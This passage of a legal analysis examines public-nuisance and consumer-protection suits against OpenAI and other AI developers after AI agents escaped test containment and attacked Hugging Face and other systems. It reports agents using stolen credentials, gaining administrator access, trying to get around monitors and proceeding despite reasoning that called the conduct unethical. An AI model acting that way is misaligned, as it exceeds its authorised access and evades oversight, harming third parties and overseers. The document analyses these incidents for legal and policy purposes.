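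The complaint alleges that OpenAI and outsiders have since found similar attacks on databases of widely used code, on public information websites and on foreign government databases that hold health records. It also alleges that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

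That number is hard to interpret because a loss of control could be anything from an agent ignoring an instruction to one entering a government database. The state complains that OpenAI has refused to give details of every incident and has answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

According to the complaint, OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. This can be reasonable, since a test of a model's hacking ability is useless if the model refuses to try. But it makes containment and supervision much more important, and the state alleges that OpenAI neglected both. Headwaters Wire reports that the complaint accuses the company of lacking the continuous monitoring required by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

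The UCL claim is partly about deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and the state says this was misleading.

### Who should pay for protection

In its complaint, California treats the danger itself as a public harm. The state calls OpenAI's testing a continuing threat to "any computer or network connected to the internet" and argues that governments, businesses and ordinary users should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It also mentions power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and banks, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026).

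The argument about cost is partly about who can prevent the harm most cheaply. OpenAI can secure its own tests. If it doesn't, everyone with a computer has to prepare for the harm they might cause. Suppose a million California organizations each spent an extra $500 a year on defenses (an invented figure). The total would be $500 million a year, probably far more than the cost of supervising the tests properly.

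The argument also helps the state show that the injury is public. A hospital that no agent ever attacks may still have to pay for better security, so the harm extends well beyond Hugging Face.

But the hospital needs most of that security anyway, because human criminals attack hospitals too. The state would have trouble showing how much of the bill resulted from OpenAI's tests. The Orange County opioid plaintiffs lost because of a similar problem. Even if the state could show this, a suit in the people's name cannot recover money already spent on protection. The security costs are therefore a better reason to make OpenAI test safely than to make it reimburse anyone.

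### An activity instead of a product

The state's claim concerns OpenAI's own conduct rather than a product it sold. In the solvent factory example, it corresponds to the vapor drifting over the town rather than the unlabeled tin. The experimental models were not on the market, and Hugging Face was not injured as a customer. OpenAI chose the models, removed the safeguards, started the tests and could stop them. No doctor, pharmacist or landlord made a decision that came between OpenAI's conduct and the harm.

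Many of the objections to product-based nuisance claims therefore have little force here. Even Oklahoma's supreme court accepted that quarry dust and a leaking pipeline could be nuisances. Ohio's statute covers making, marketing or selling a product, and a test inside a company is not obviously any of those. A judge who worries that nuisance will displace product liability can allow this claim without deciding whether nuisance law applies to ordinary consumer products.

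The control requirement is also less of an obstacle. In a state that has it, such as Rhode Island, OpenAI could argue that it had no control over its agents by the time they reached Hugging Face. That argument would be awkward, because California's main allegation is that the company lost control of them.

That argument should fail. Suppose a company removes its guard dogs' muzzles for training, and the dogs keep getting over the fence. The company does not control a dog that has escaped, but it does control the kennel, which is the nuisance. California's courts would not even need to find that the company controlled the kennel, because under the ConAgra lead paint ruling a defendant can be liable without controlling the hazard.

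A claim over a released model would be harder to classify as concerning either an activity or a product. If one of OpenAI's commercial models broke into a network while a customer was using it, OpenAI could say that the suit concerned a product and that the customer had chosen the task. But OpenAI would still be running the model on its own computers, so it could not claim to have given up control as completely as a paint maker does.

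Porcaro, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, goes further than California and argues that advanced AI should be legally classed as an ultrahazardous activity, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. People who carry on such an activity must generally pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful, so a plaintiff would not have to argue over what the company knew. However, one traditional reason for calling an activity ultrahazardous is that reasonable care cannot make it safe, whereas California assumes in its complaint that OpenAI could have tested its models safely and chose not to. A judge could accept the state's narrower theory without deciding that all advanced AI is ultrahazardous.

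### Whether separate break-ins invade a public right

Breaking into Hugging Face's servers wrongs the company that owns them, and 80 break-ins might be only 80 private wrongs, like the losses of the landowners along the polluted stream. California's statute also requires a public nuisance to affect a community or a considerable number of people "at the same time". Attacks on a code database in one month and a government website in another may affect entirely different people.

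The state's best answer is that the nuisance is the testing, not the individual break-ins. Each break-in harms a particular victim, but the testing endangers everyone who depends on the networks. In Merrill's example of gunpowder stored in a city, the neighbors likewise had a complaint before anything exploded. On this view, the public right is something like a right to use those networks without being exposed to attacks from a company's experiments.

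To win on that theory, the state must show that the danger is large, since a remote possibility of an attack on a power grid would not be a substantial interference. The agents' record helps the state, because if they can get into a foreign health database, they could plausibly get into a Californian one. But a judge would want to know how many of the 80 incidents involved computers outside OpenAI.

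Some of the targets also look like shared resources. If an agent corrupted a database of code used by thousands of applications, the harm would be more like contaminating a water main than committing a burglary. The public right at stake would be a more natural one than the right California's judges recognized in the lead paint case. The state would still need evidence that the attacks disrupted those services or put their users in real danger.

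OpenAI could reply that this would make every data breach a public nuisance, since a retailer with weak passwords also exposes many people at once. But it is reasonable to distinguish failing to keep attackers out from creating them. The retailer exposes its own customers, while OpenAI allegedly endangered strangers who had no dealings with it.

Geography is less of a problem here than in the climate suits. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, and some of the other known victims were abroad. But OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California is regulating a company within its own borders, as the paper mill case allows, rather than one in another state. The state must still show that the testing endangers Californians, but an agent that can reach a server in New York can presumably also reach one in California.

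### What OpenAI knew

Under the lead paint ruling, California must prove that OpenAI actually knew of the hazard. The complaint contains much evidence that the company knew its models were dangerous. OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and it allegedly knew that its models could behave destructively and deceptively to finish a task.

OpenAI could use those warnings in a failure-to-warn case to argue that the public already knew about the danger. In a nuisance case, they would help the state, because a company that has publicly described a hazard cannot easily deny knowing about it.

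The state also needs to show that OpenAI knew its containment was inadequate, and the complaint is less definite on this point. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The difference could decide the case, because OpenAI could only have ignored signs that somebody there saw, while missing them may be only carelessness. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

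A complaint that a nonprofit filed in September offers more specific evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. By July 10, agents were using stolen credentials against Hugging Face. If OpenAI's staff understood on July 5 that agents had compromised the system, they restarted the tests knowing that the containment had already failed once. If they thought it was an ordinary technical fault, the state's case on knowledge is weaker.

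As with the paint companies, knowledge of a serious risk is enough, so OpenAI did not have to foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI certainly knew of the risk by August, even if it did not in early July, so its position is worse for any later tests it ran without adequate safeguards.

### Whether anything remains to abate

An abatement order needs a hazard that still exists, and the attack on Hugging Face ended in July. Unlike lead paint, which stays on a wall until somebody removes it, a cyberattack is over once the attackers are out, so a judge will ask what OpenAI would have to stop doing.

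The state alleges that the way OpenAI develops models is a continuing hazard. According to Headwaters Wire, the state notes in its complaint that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and ended it on October 1. The restart helps the state because it shows that the company could stop and chose to resume. But it doesn't show that OpenAI resumed training in the same way. If the company fixed its containment and monitoring before or during the pause, the state may be suing over a danger that has largely passed.

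The dates of the 80 incidents therefore matter as much as their number. If 75 occurred before August and five afterward, that would suggest the repairs were working, while an even spread would suggest they were not. OpenAI has this information, and the state could demand it as evidence in the lawsuit even if the earlier subpoenas did not yield it.

If OpenAI could show that it had fixed the problem, the state would still have a claim for penalties under the UCL. Headwaters Wire reports that it wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every violation. The total depends on what the judge counts as a violation:

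| What counts as one violation | Number | Total for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control in testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each hostile move against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each Californian whom OpenAI misled | 1 million (an invented figure) | $5 billion |

A penalty of $400,000 would make no difference to a company of OpenAI's size. To get much more, the state would probably have to rely on claims of deception, as New Mexico did when it won its largest awards against Meta under consumer protection law. The state also wants disgorgement, the surrender of money gained through wrongdoing, but it is hard to say what OpenAI earned from experimental models it had not yet sold. Barmann reports that the suit seeks damages, though the complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief.

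The nuisance claim is therefore most useful for changing how OpenAI tests its models. The UCL also allows an injunction, and the two claims overlap because creating a public nuisance is unlawful in California and unlawful business practices violate the UCL. Nuisance adds a basis for an injunction without requiring proof that OpenAI misled anyone or broke a more specific statute. It may also support an abatement fund, perhaps to help hospitals or small utilities find out whether agents have entered their systems. Using the fund to replace their ordinary security budgets would be much harder to justify as abatement.

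### Statutory authority and SB 53

Section 3482 of California's Civil Code provides a defense to nuisance claims for acts done under a statute's express authority. OpenAI might base this defense on SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state. OpenAI could argue that legislators knew developers would test dangerous capabilities and chose to regulate that testing instead of banning it.

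This defense looks weak. SB 53 does not license anyone to test a model, and the legislature can hardly have meant to let a model attack another company. The law also requires a company to follow its own safety framework, so it seems unlikely to authorize tests that allegedly violated that framework.

OpenAI could make a better argument that the court should defer to the legislature, which has decided how to regulate frontier AI, and not add stricter rules under a nuisance statute from the 1870s. Maryland's high court accepted a similar argument about opioids. But SB 53 is much less extensive than drug regulation. It mostly requires disclosure, and its definition of catastrophic risk concerns events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused no harm on that scale. A court that deferred to SB 53 would therefore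 leave a large gap, because the statute is mainly about incidents far more serious than those that have actually happened.

Bonta's choice of claims fits that gap. The complaint's title page cites the UCL and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, which the attorney general can also enforce. OpenAI could also ask a judge to wait for Congress. Barmann notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both support a comprehensive AI bill there, but Congress has not passed it, so it does not authorize anything.

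### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over misalignment, a problem he said every major AI lab has identified. Misalignment means that a model acts in ways its developers did not intend. According to Barmann, Pusateri also said that OpenAI took the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry.

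This has some merit as a complaint about fairness, because a court order would bind only OpenAI, while its competitors could go on testing as before. The New Mexico judge refused to order some changes to Meta's apps partly for that reason. But teenagers who leave Instagram can go straight to TikTok, whereas better supervision of OpenAI's tests would not increase the danger to anyone outside the company.

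As a legal defense, the statement could hurt OpenAI. The California lead paint judges inferred that leading manufacturers knew what their industry knew. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI can hardly argue that the attack was unforeseeable. California already calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction.

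No court had ruled on the state's claims as of early December 2026. If the case goes to trial, a judge will probably decide all of it, because California gives defendants no jury in suits for abatement or under the UCL, even when the state seeks penalties.

### The nonprofit suit of September 29

Seven weeks before Bonta sued, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, filed a suit over the attack in the same court. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was doing nothing.

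Hugging Face would have been in a much better position to sue. It could seek damages for the intrusion, and it could probably satisfy the special injury rule for a private suit over a public nuisance, because an attack on its servers is different in kind from the fear of one. LASST had no such injury and sued under the UCL rather than for nuisance, using California's computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, to show that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful.

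Even under the UCL, a private plaintiff must show some injury of its own. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack. That may be enough, because California's supreme court accepted a similar injury in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against an insurer, provided that the group was pursuing its existing mission and not preparing to sue. OpenAI will probably ask which of LASST's hours went toward preparing this lawsuit, since suing AI companies is a large part of LASST's work.

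The computer crime statute forbids knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing someone to access it, without permission. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It points out that the company disabled the agents' cyber guardrails and gave them tasks they could not solve as intended.

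LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously. This helps LASST answer the claim that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking, but it does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to Bot Mutiny, a report by METR, a research nonprofit, found that some agents' written reasoning described the conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written those words on a work assignment, a court might well treat the employee's knowledge as the company's. But if an agent is legally just a tool, LASST has to find a person at OpenAI who knew. Section 1714.46 does not settle whether an agent should be treated like an employee or a tool.

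The nuisance claim avoids part of this difficulty because Bonta has to prove only that OpenAI knowingly helped create the hazard, not that anyone there knew about a particular break-in. LASST comes closest to that theory in its separate argument that OpenAI's practices are unfair because they leave other people to pay for the harm. As evidence, it cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organizations to make cyber defense an immediate priority. The advice was sensible, but the letter is awkward for OpenAI because its own agents had just shown why such defense was needed.

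OpenAI called the attack a serious incident, said it had taken "a series of actions in response", and described the LASST suit as "completely without merit".

LASST asks for a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI to knowingly access computers without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. It would also include a broader ban on knowingly using unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. Because the first ban covers only knowing access, the July attack would not have violated it if OpenAI really learned of the attack only afterward. The broader ban might cover the attack, but it leaves OpenAI to guess which tests are unfair. To prevent another attack, a judge would have to specify how OpenAI must isolate its tests, who must watch them, and when they must stop.

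## Suits asking courts to stop new AI models before harm occurs

California and LASST want a court to make OpenAI test its models more safely. Other plaintiffs want courts to stop companies from developing new models. Florida has asked for an order forbidding OpenAI to develop them without outside safeguards, and a group of nonprofits wants five companies to stop developing their most advanced models. Both cite past incidents, but the worst harm they hope to prevent has not occurred.

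### When a court will act before the harm

Lawyers call this kind of claim anticipatory nuisance. Under the usual rule, a judge may forbid an activity that is highly likely to become a nuisance and do serious harm. If the harm is only possible, the plaintiff has to wait until it occurs to sue. Some courts ask whether the harm is imminent, which depends on both how soon and how likely it is.

In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court found the danger from a chemical waste site great enough to act before the site had harmed the village. A company was burying hazardous waste above an abandoned coal mine, with permits from the state's environmental agency. Experts testified that the mine was likely to subside, which could crack the ground and let the chemicals escape. The court ordered the company to close the site, dig up the waste and take it away.

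Neighbors in Hartford, Connecticut, failed the same test in *Nicholson v. Connecticut Half-Way House* (1966), when they sued to stop a charity from opening a home for newly released prisoners on their street. A trial judge granted the injunction, but Connecticut's highest court reversed it because the neighbors offered only their fears about what the residents might do and what would happen to house prices.

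An AI model that nobody has trained yet is more like the Hartford halfway house than the Illinois waste site. Geologists could explain how the waste already in the ground in Illinois would get out, while the harm feared in Hartford depended on the choices of people who had not moved in yet. No expert can examine an untrained model, but its developer has a record with earlier models, and a bad record makes the fear of harm much less speculative.

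### A small chance of an enormous harm

Read literally, the "highly probable" test rules out an injunction against a disaster that experts think is unlikely but would kill a great many people. Howard Ryan, one of the judges in the Wilsonville case, argued in a separate opinion that the more severe the harm, the less likely it should have to be before a court steps in. A similar view appears in the Restatement (Second)'s comments on injunctions.

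Ryan's rule in effect multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. A hypothetical factory with a 50 percent chance of killing ten people would cause five deaths on average, while a hypothetical project with a 0.1 percent chance of killing a million would cause a thousand. The case for an injunction is therefore much stronger against the project, even though it will almost certainly hurt nobody.

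A plaintiff can always offset a tiny probability of harm by alleging a bigger catastrophe. In 2008 two men sued in federal court in Honolulu over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A judge who considered only the size of that harm would have had to shut the collider down. The men relied on environmental review law rather than nuisance, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2010, partly because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury.

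Ryan's rule therefore seems sensible only if the plaintiff has to prove the probability, however low, with evidence. Plaintiffs suing AI companies have an advantage over the collider's opponents here, because the physicists who ran the collider said it was safe, whereas leaders of AI companies have warned that their own technology could destroy civilization. A court can generally use a company's own statements as evidence against it.

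But those warnings mostly concern advanced AI in general over a number of years. Suppose an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, and developers will release fifty more major models before anyone knows whether it will happen (again, invented figures). If the risk is spread evenly, each model adds about a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe. A plaintiff who wants to stop one company's next model would have to justify the order with that number, unless they had specific evidence against that model or that company.

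### Florida's ten counts

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Highlands County on June 1, 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint is mostly about ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children.

| Count | Claim | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive trade practices | OpenAI sold a dangerous chatbot as safe and reliable |
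| 4 | Unfair trade practices, based on federal children's privacy law | OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent |
| 5–6 | Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI did not test ChatGPT adequately, and Altman pushed out GPT-4o without sufficient safety review |
| 7 | Strict liability for design | ChatGPT volunteers suggestions about self-harm and violence, and safer designs were feasible |
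| 8 | Strict liability for failure to warn | OpenAI did not warn about self-harm, violence, addiction or cognitive decline |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation, against OpenAI only | OpenAI falsely told families that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
| 10 | Public nuisance | The conduct in the other nine counts harms public health |

The nuisance count adds few facts. Florida alleges that everything in the earlier counts, taken together, has injured the public's right to "health, safety, and peace", and that OpenAI knew or should have known it would. "Should have known" is a lower standard than the actual knowledge that judges required in California's lead paint case. Failure to warn appears in six of the ten counts, including nuisance, so Florida has not chosen between the two theories.

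The nuisance claim is weakest on whether there was interference with a public right. Users talk to ChatGPT one at a time, and in opioid cases, judges in Oklahoma and Maryland refused to treat many individual injuries as a violation of a public right. Uthmeier also faces an unhelpful Florida precedent, *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), in which a state appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's nuisance suit against gun makers. The county wanted a judge to order safer guns, which the court saw as an attempt to regulate firearms through the judiciary. Uthmeier can answer that Florida's legislature had barred counties from regulating guns, whereas he represents the state itself.

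Florida's nuisance count seeks money and an injunction to abate the nuisance, while its negligence and strict liability counts seek only damages. The trade practices counts also allow injunctions, along with civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Florida says tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If a court found one willful violation for each of 10,000 of those children, the penalties could reach $100 million.

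In the count about ChatGPT's design, Florida says OpenAI and Altman have themselves acknowledged that the dangers include human extinction. Yet Florida did not originally ask the court to stop new models. It asked for orders requiring OpenAI to warn people about ChatGPT's risks, stop misrepresenting those risks, stop collecting young children's data without consent, and end the practices described in the complaint.

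OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September the federal court sent it back. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the court found no federal jurisdiction over state consumer claims that depend on a violation of federal law, and no "complete preemption", the doctrine that turns a state claim into a federal one when Congress has taken over a whole subject. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims.

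### The motion to stop new models

The attack on Hugging Face changed what Florida wanted. On August 3, Uthmeier and 14 other state attorneys general (2026) wrote to Altman that OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products posed an "imminent risk". On September 28, Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. As Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, describes the motion, Florida wants the judge to forbid OpenAI to:

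- develop new models without independent safety guardrails
- let minors in Florida use ChatGPT
- collect data from children under 13 without their parents' consent
- misrepresent ChatGPT's safety, reliability or accuracy
- make ChatGPT seem human, including by having it write in the first person, or have it prolong conversations to keep users engaged

Florida's evidence about new models includes the Hugging Face attack, another on the coding service RubyGems, attempted attacks on US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics site. Florida also cites a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had, for example, escaped test environments or tried to get around monitors. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of the incidents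 investigated so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

That record shows that containment fails often. It is much weaker evidence of how often failures lead to disaster, because most of these did not. Florida could reply that a more capable model might do more damage with the same kind of escape. This is plausible, but the judge would be predicting the behavior of a model that does not yet exist.

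To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a plaintiff normally has to show a likelihood of irreparable harm, the lack of an adequate remedy in damages, a substantial likelihood of winning, and a benefit to the public. Likelihood of winning is the hardest to show for the request about new models, because the June complaint concerns a chatbot already on the market. A temporary injunction is supposed to protect what the plaintiff could win at the end of the case, and proof that ChatGPT harms teenagers would not by itself show that OpenAI must stop training other models. Florida could amend its complaint to cover OpenAI's experiments, but unless it does, the requests about children and advertising fit the case far better.

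The request also reaches well beyond Florida. A judge in Highlands County can keep Florida's teenagers off ChatGPT without affecting people in other states, but an order against building a model would in effect apply worldwide, because OpenAI does not build a separate one for each state. California, by contrast, is asking its own courts to regulate a company based in San Francisco.

Florida argues that OpenAI has publicly called for restraint. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state wrote in its motion. Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". A developer can consistently support a limit on everyone while opposing one that lets its competitors move ahead, and it can call for a law without admitting that existing law already forbids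 the conduct.

### What the training pause proves

Pusateri also pointed to the training pause that OpenAI had announced the Friday before the motion. The company had said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on the day of the motion because of safety concerns researchers had raised during internal testing.

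The pause ended on October 1, three days after Florida filed. OpenAI can argue that its own staff found problems and the company acted on them, as a responsible developer should. Florida can respond that a pause of less than a week, which the company alone could end, is no substitute for outside oversight. Courts are generally wary of letting a defendant escape an injunction by stopping on its own, because it can start again.

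The pause also weakens any claim that a temporary stop would be ruinous. But it does not show how damaging a stop of several months would be, and the case could easily take longer than that.

The judge had not decided the motion by mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) also lists it as under deliberation.

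### Eight more states

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Six of them had signed the August letter. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states use the same lawyers and that their complaints have long passages in common. Including Florida's case, nine state courts are now due to consider many of the same claims at once.

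These suits seem to rest mainly on consumer protection law. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes allegations that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and did not adequately disclose known risks. Neither Xinhua nor Claims Journal mentions a nuisance claim by any of the eight states. Montana also relies on its privacy law. Iowa's suit is the closest in subject to California's nuisance case because it includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

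Even so, some of the states are seeking not only better disclosure but also orders that would bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. That is an ambitious request under a consumer protection law, because an unreleased model has not deceived any customer in Nebraska. The states would have a stronger argument that OpenAI promised careful development and broke that promise, but the natural remedy would be an order to keep the promise or stop making it.

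The wording also reverses the burden of proof. In an ordinary anticipatory nuisance case, the plaintiff must show that harm is highly probable. Under the order these states want, OpenAI would have to show that a model is safe before building it. Legislatures often impose such a burden, as with new drugs, and they usually create an agency to decide what counts as proof. Here a judge would have to decide what it means for a model to be aligned, and with whose values. Different judges could give different answers about the same model.

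### Four nonprofits against five companies

The broadest of these suits, *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, was filed in San Francisco on November 12, four days before California's. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division.

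The nonprofits want an order barring all five companies from further developing their most advanced models. Claims Journal gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples. The nonprofits say the companies' development practices are unfair and create a public nuisance, both through past incidents and through the harm that may follow. They cite models that escaped their test environments and attacked government websites. Public Citizen also accuses the companies of developing systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

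The nonprofits also quote the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX, on the chance that AI will destroy civilization. They argue that no other industry is allowed to treat developing products that "could kill us all" as inevitable.

The New Mexico judge in the Meta case worried that restricting one company would send its users to rivals. Suing five companies together addresses that worry, because if all five stop, none gains on the others. But developers the nonprofits did not sue, including those in China, could continue. The Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale partly because it fears losing ground to China, and the companies will surely raise the same concern.

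The nonprofits must also prove their case against each of the five companies. The best-documented attacks involve OpenAI's agents and are not evidence that Meta's methods are unlawful. The nonprofits can argue that all five companies are building the same kind of dangerous technology, but that argument relies mainly on the general risk of AI, which is the hardest part of their case to prove. A judge could find that OpenAI's testing created a nuisance and still dismiss the claims against some or all of the other companies.

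### How the UCL borrows public nuisance

The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), not directly for public nuisance. California's courts describe the UCL as borrowing violations of other laws, and public nuisance is one of those violations.

This matters because a private person who sues for a public nuisance must satisfy the special injury rule by showing a harm different in kind from everyone else's. If advanced AI threatens everyone, hardly anyone can show that, and four advocacy groups would have particular trouble. Under the UCL's separate standing rule, a private plaintiff must instead have suffered an actual injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice. The loss can be small, and thousands of others may have suffered the same one.

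In 2004, California voters began requiring private plaintiffs to show a loss of their own. Until then, anyone could sue on behalf of the general public, and some lawyers had used the law to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. The attorney general and certain other government lawyers can still sue without showing a loss, as Bonta did.

An advocacy group's most likely loss is staff time. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California*, the 2023 case on which LASST's suit also depends, the doctors' association had diverted its staff from other work for an estimated 200 to 250 hours.

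Each of the five companies can ask how its own conduct harmed the nonprofits. If a group's staff spent a hundred hours dealing with the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI caused that loss of time, not Google. General campaigning against AI is also a doubtful basis for claiming harm, since a group whose regular work is campaigning has not obviously diverted staff from other work.

The companies could argue that this arrangement evades the special injury rule. The nuisance statute lets private plaintiffs sue over a public nuisance if it specially injures them, "but not otherwise". The California Supreme Court has said that plaintiffs cannot use the UCL to get around an absolute bar in another law. But it has also let people sue under the UCL over violations of statutes that they could not enforce directly.

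The nonprofits seem to have the stronger argument. The special injury rule limits suits "for a public nuisance", and voters wrote a separate rule for suits under the UCL. The old fear that a defendant would pay a hundred times for one act also has little force, because private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the UCL. However, the special injury rule's words "but not otherwise" are unusually emphatic, and a judge who disliked the suit could rely on them.

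The UCL also lets a court stop anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage in unfair competition", so the nonprofits need not wait for a company to begin training a particular model before suing. But if the unlawful practice is a public nuisance, they still have to show that the training would create one.

The plaintiffs' claim that the companies' practices are unfair could help here, because it need not meet every element of nuisance. California's courts have not settled on one test of unfairness in consumer cases. Under one version, a judge weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. A small chance of enormous harm could count for more under that version than under the "highly probable" test, though the judge would still need some evidence of how likely the harm is.

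### Political questions and the limits of a judge's knowledge

The companies can argue that whether to halt frontier AI is a political question, which judges must leave to elected officials. OpenAI raised this defense in an earlier suit in Hawaii. The doctrine applies when the Constitution gives a decision to another branch of government, or when a judge has no legal standard to apply. The best-known version governs federal courts, but state courts have their own.

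The early climate suits show how uncertain the defense is. One federal judge used it to dismiss California's nuisance claim against carmakers in 2007, and another used it to dismiss Kivalina's claim in 2009. The same year, a federal appeals court rejected it in the suit against the power companies, reasoning that judges had decided pollution cases under nuisance law for a century. The US Supreme Court later ended that suit because of the Clean Air Act, not because of the defense.

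The defense looks weak against a claim about a particular attack or testing method, because courts regularly decide whether a company has endangered its neighbors. It is stronger against a suit seeking a general freeze. The test in nuisance law is whether conduct is unreasonable. There is no rule for how capable a model may be before development should stop, and a judge who set such a limit would be making policy for the whole country.

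A related objection is that judges lack the expertise. The US Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in 2011, when it said the EPA was better suited than judges to set limits on carbon dioxide. But Congress had given the EPA that job, and it has given no agency comparable power over frontier AI. If a court defers to experts, there may be none with the authority to decide. Judges can also hear from experts, as the Illinois landfill decision shows. They can appoint monitors and order a company to meet a standard without designing the equipment themselves.

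The nonprofits have to prove both their own loss and the future harm they want to prevent, and defendants can challenge either as speculative. Their own loss may be a few hundred hours of staff time, which they have already spent and can easily document. A group could easily prove that loss but fail to prove the future harm.

Whether a nonprofit can sue depends partly on the court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held, in a case about an abortion drug, that a group cannot sue in federal court merely because it spent money opposing the defendant's conduct. California's state courts are less strict about who can sue, so the nonprofits have a strong reason to stay there.

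### What a freeze would cost

California's courts weigh the harm from a nuisance against the social usefulness of the conduct, so the value of new models counts in the companies' favor. The companies will argue that a halt would delay medical research and useful software, and would deprive people who defend computer networks of better tools. Some of these benefits are as speculative as the dangers, but a judge who considers speculative dangers must also consider speculative benefits.

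A freeze might also stop work that makes existing models safer, because developers often fix a model's faults by training it further. If "further development" included such training, the order would leave millions of people using models with known defects. The nonprofits would need an exception for safety work, which would give the companies an incentive to describe much of their work as safety work.

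In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), a federal appeals court required a company to stop dumping huge amounts of mining waste into Lake Superior but let its plant stay open while it switched to safer disposal on land. The waste contained fibers similar to asbestos, and nobody could say how likely they were to make people ill. The trial judge had ordered the plant to shut at once, which would have put about 3,000 people out of work. The appeals court relied mostly on pollution statutes to end the discharge, and it gave the company reasonable time to comply because the danger was serious but unproven.

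A similar order for AI would let companies keep developing models as long as they contained their experiments, accepted independent checks and stopped when agents escaped. Florida's request is closer to this than the nonprofits', since it would allow new models that have independent guardrails. A judge would still have to decide who counts as independent and what the guardrails must do. Those are hard questions, but courts have much more experience deciding how a company should carry out a dangerous activity than whether a technology should advance at all.

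## Public nuisance and warning duties tested on frontier AI

Suppose an AI model breaks into a California city's emergency dispatch system and shuts it down for a day, and several people die because no ambulance comes. Everyone in the city relies on that system, including people who never call it, so the shutdown is more like a blocked highway than a series of separate injuries. The city has a fairly strong claim that the attack interfered with a public right. Whether it can win against the model's developer depends largely on how the attack came about. A criminal might have used the model through the developer's service or altered a copy the developer had published, or the model might have escaped from one of the developer's tests.

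### Misuse through the developer's own service

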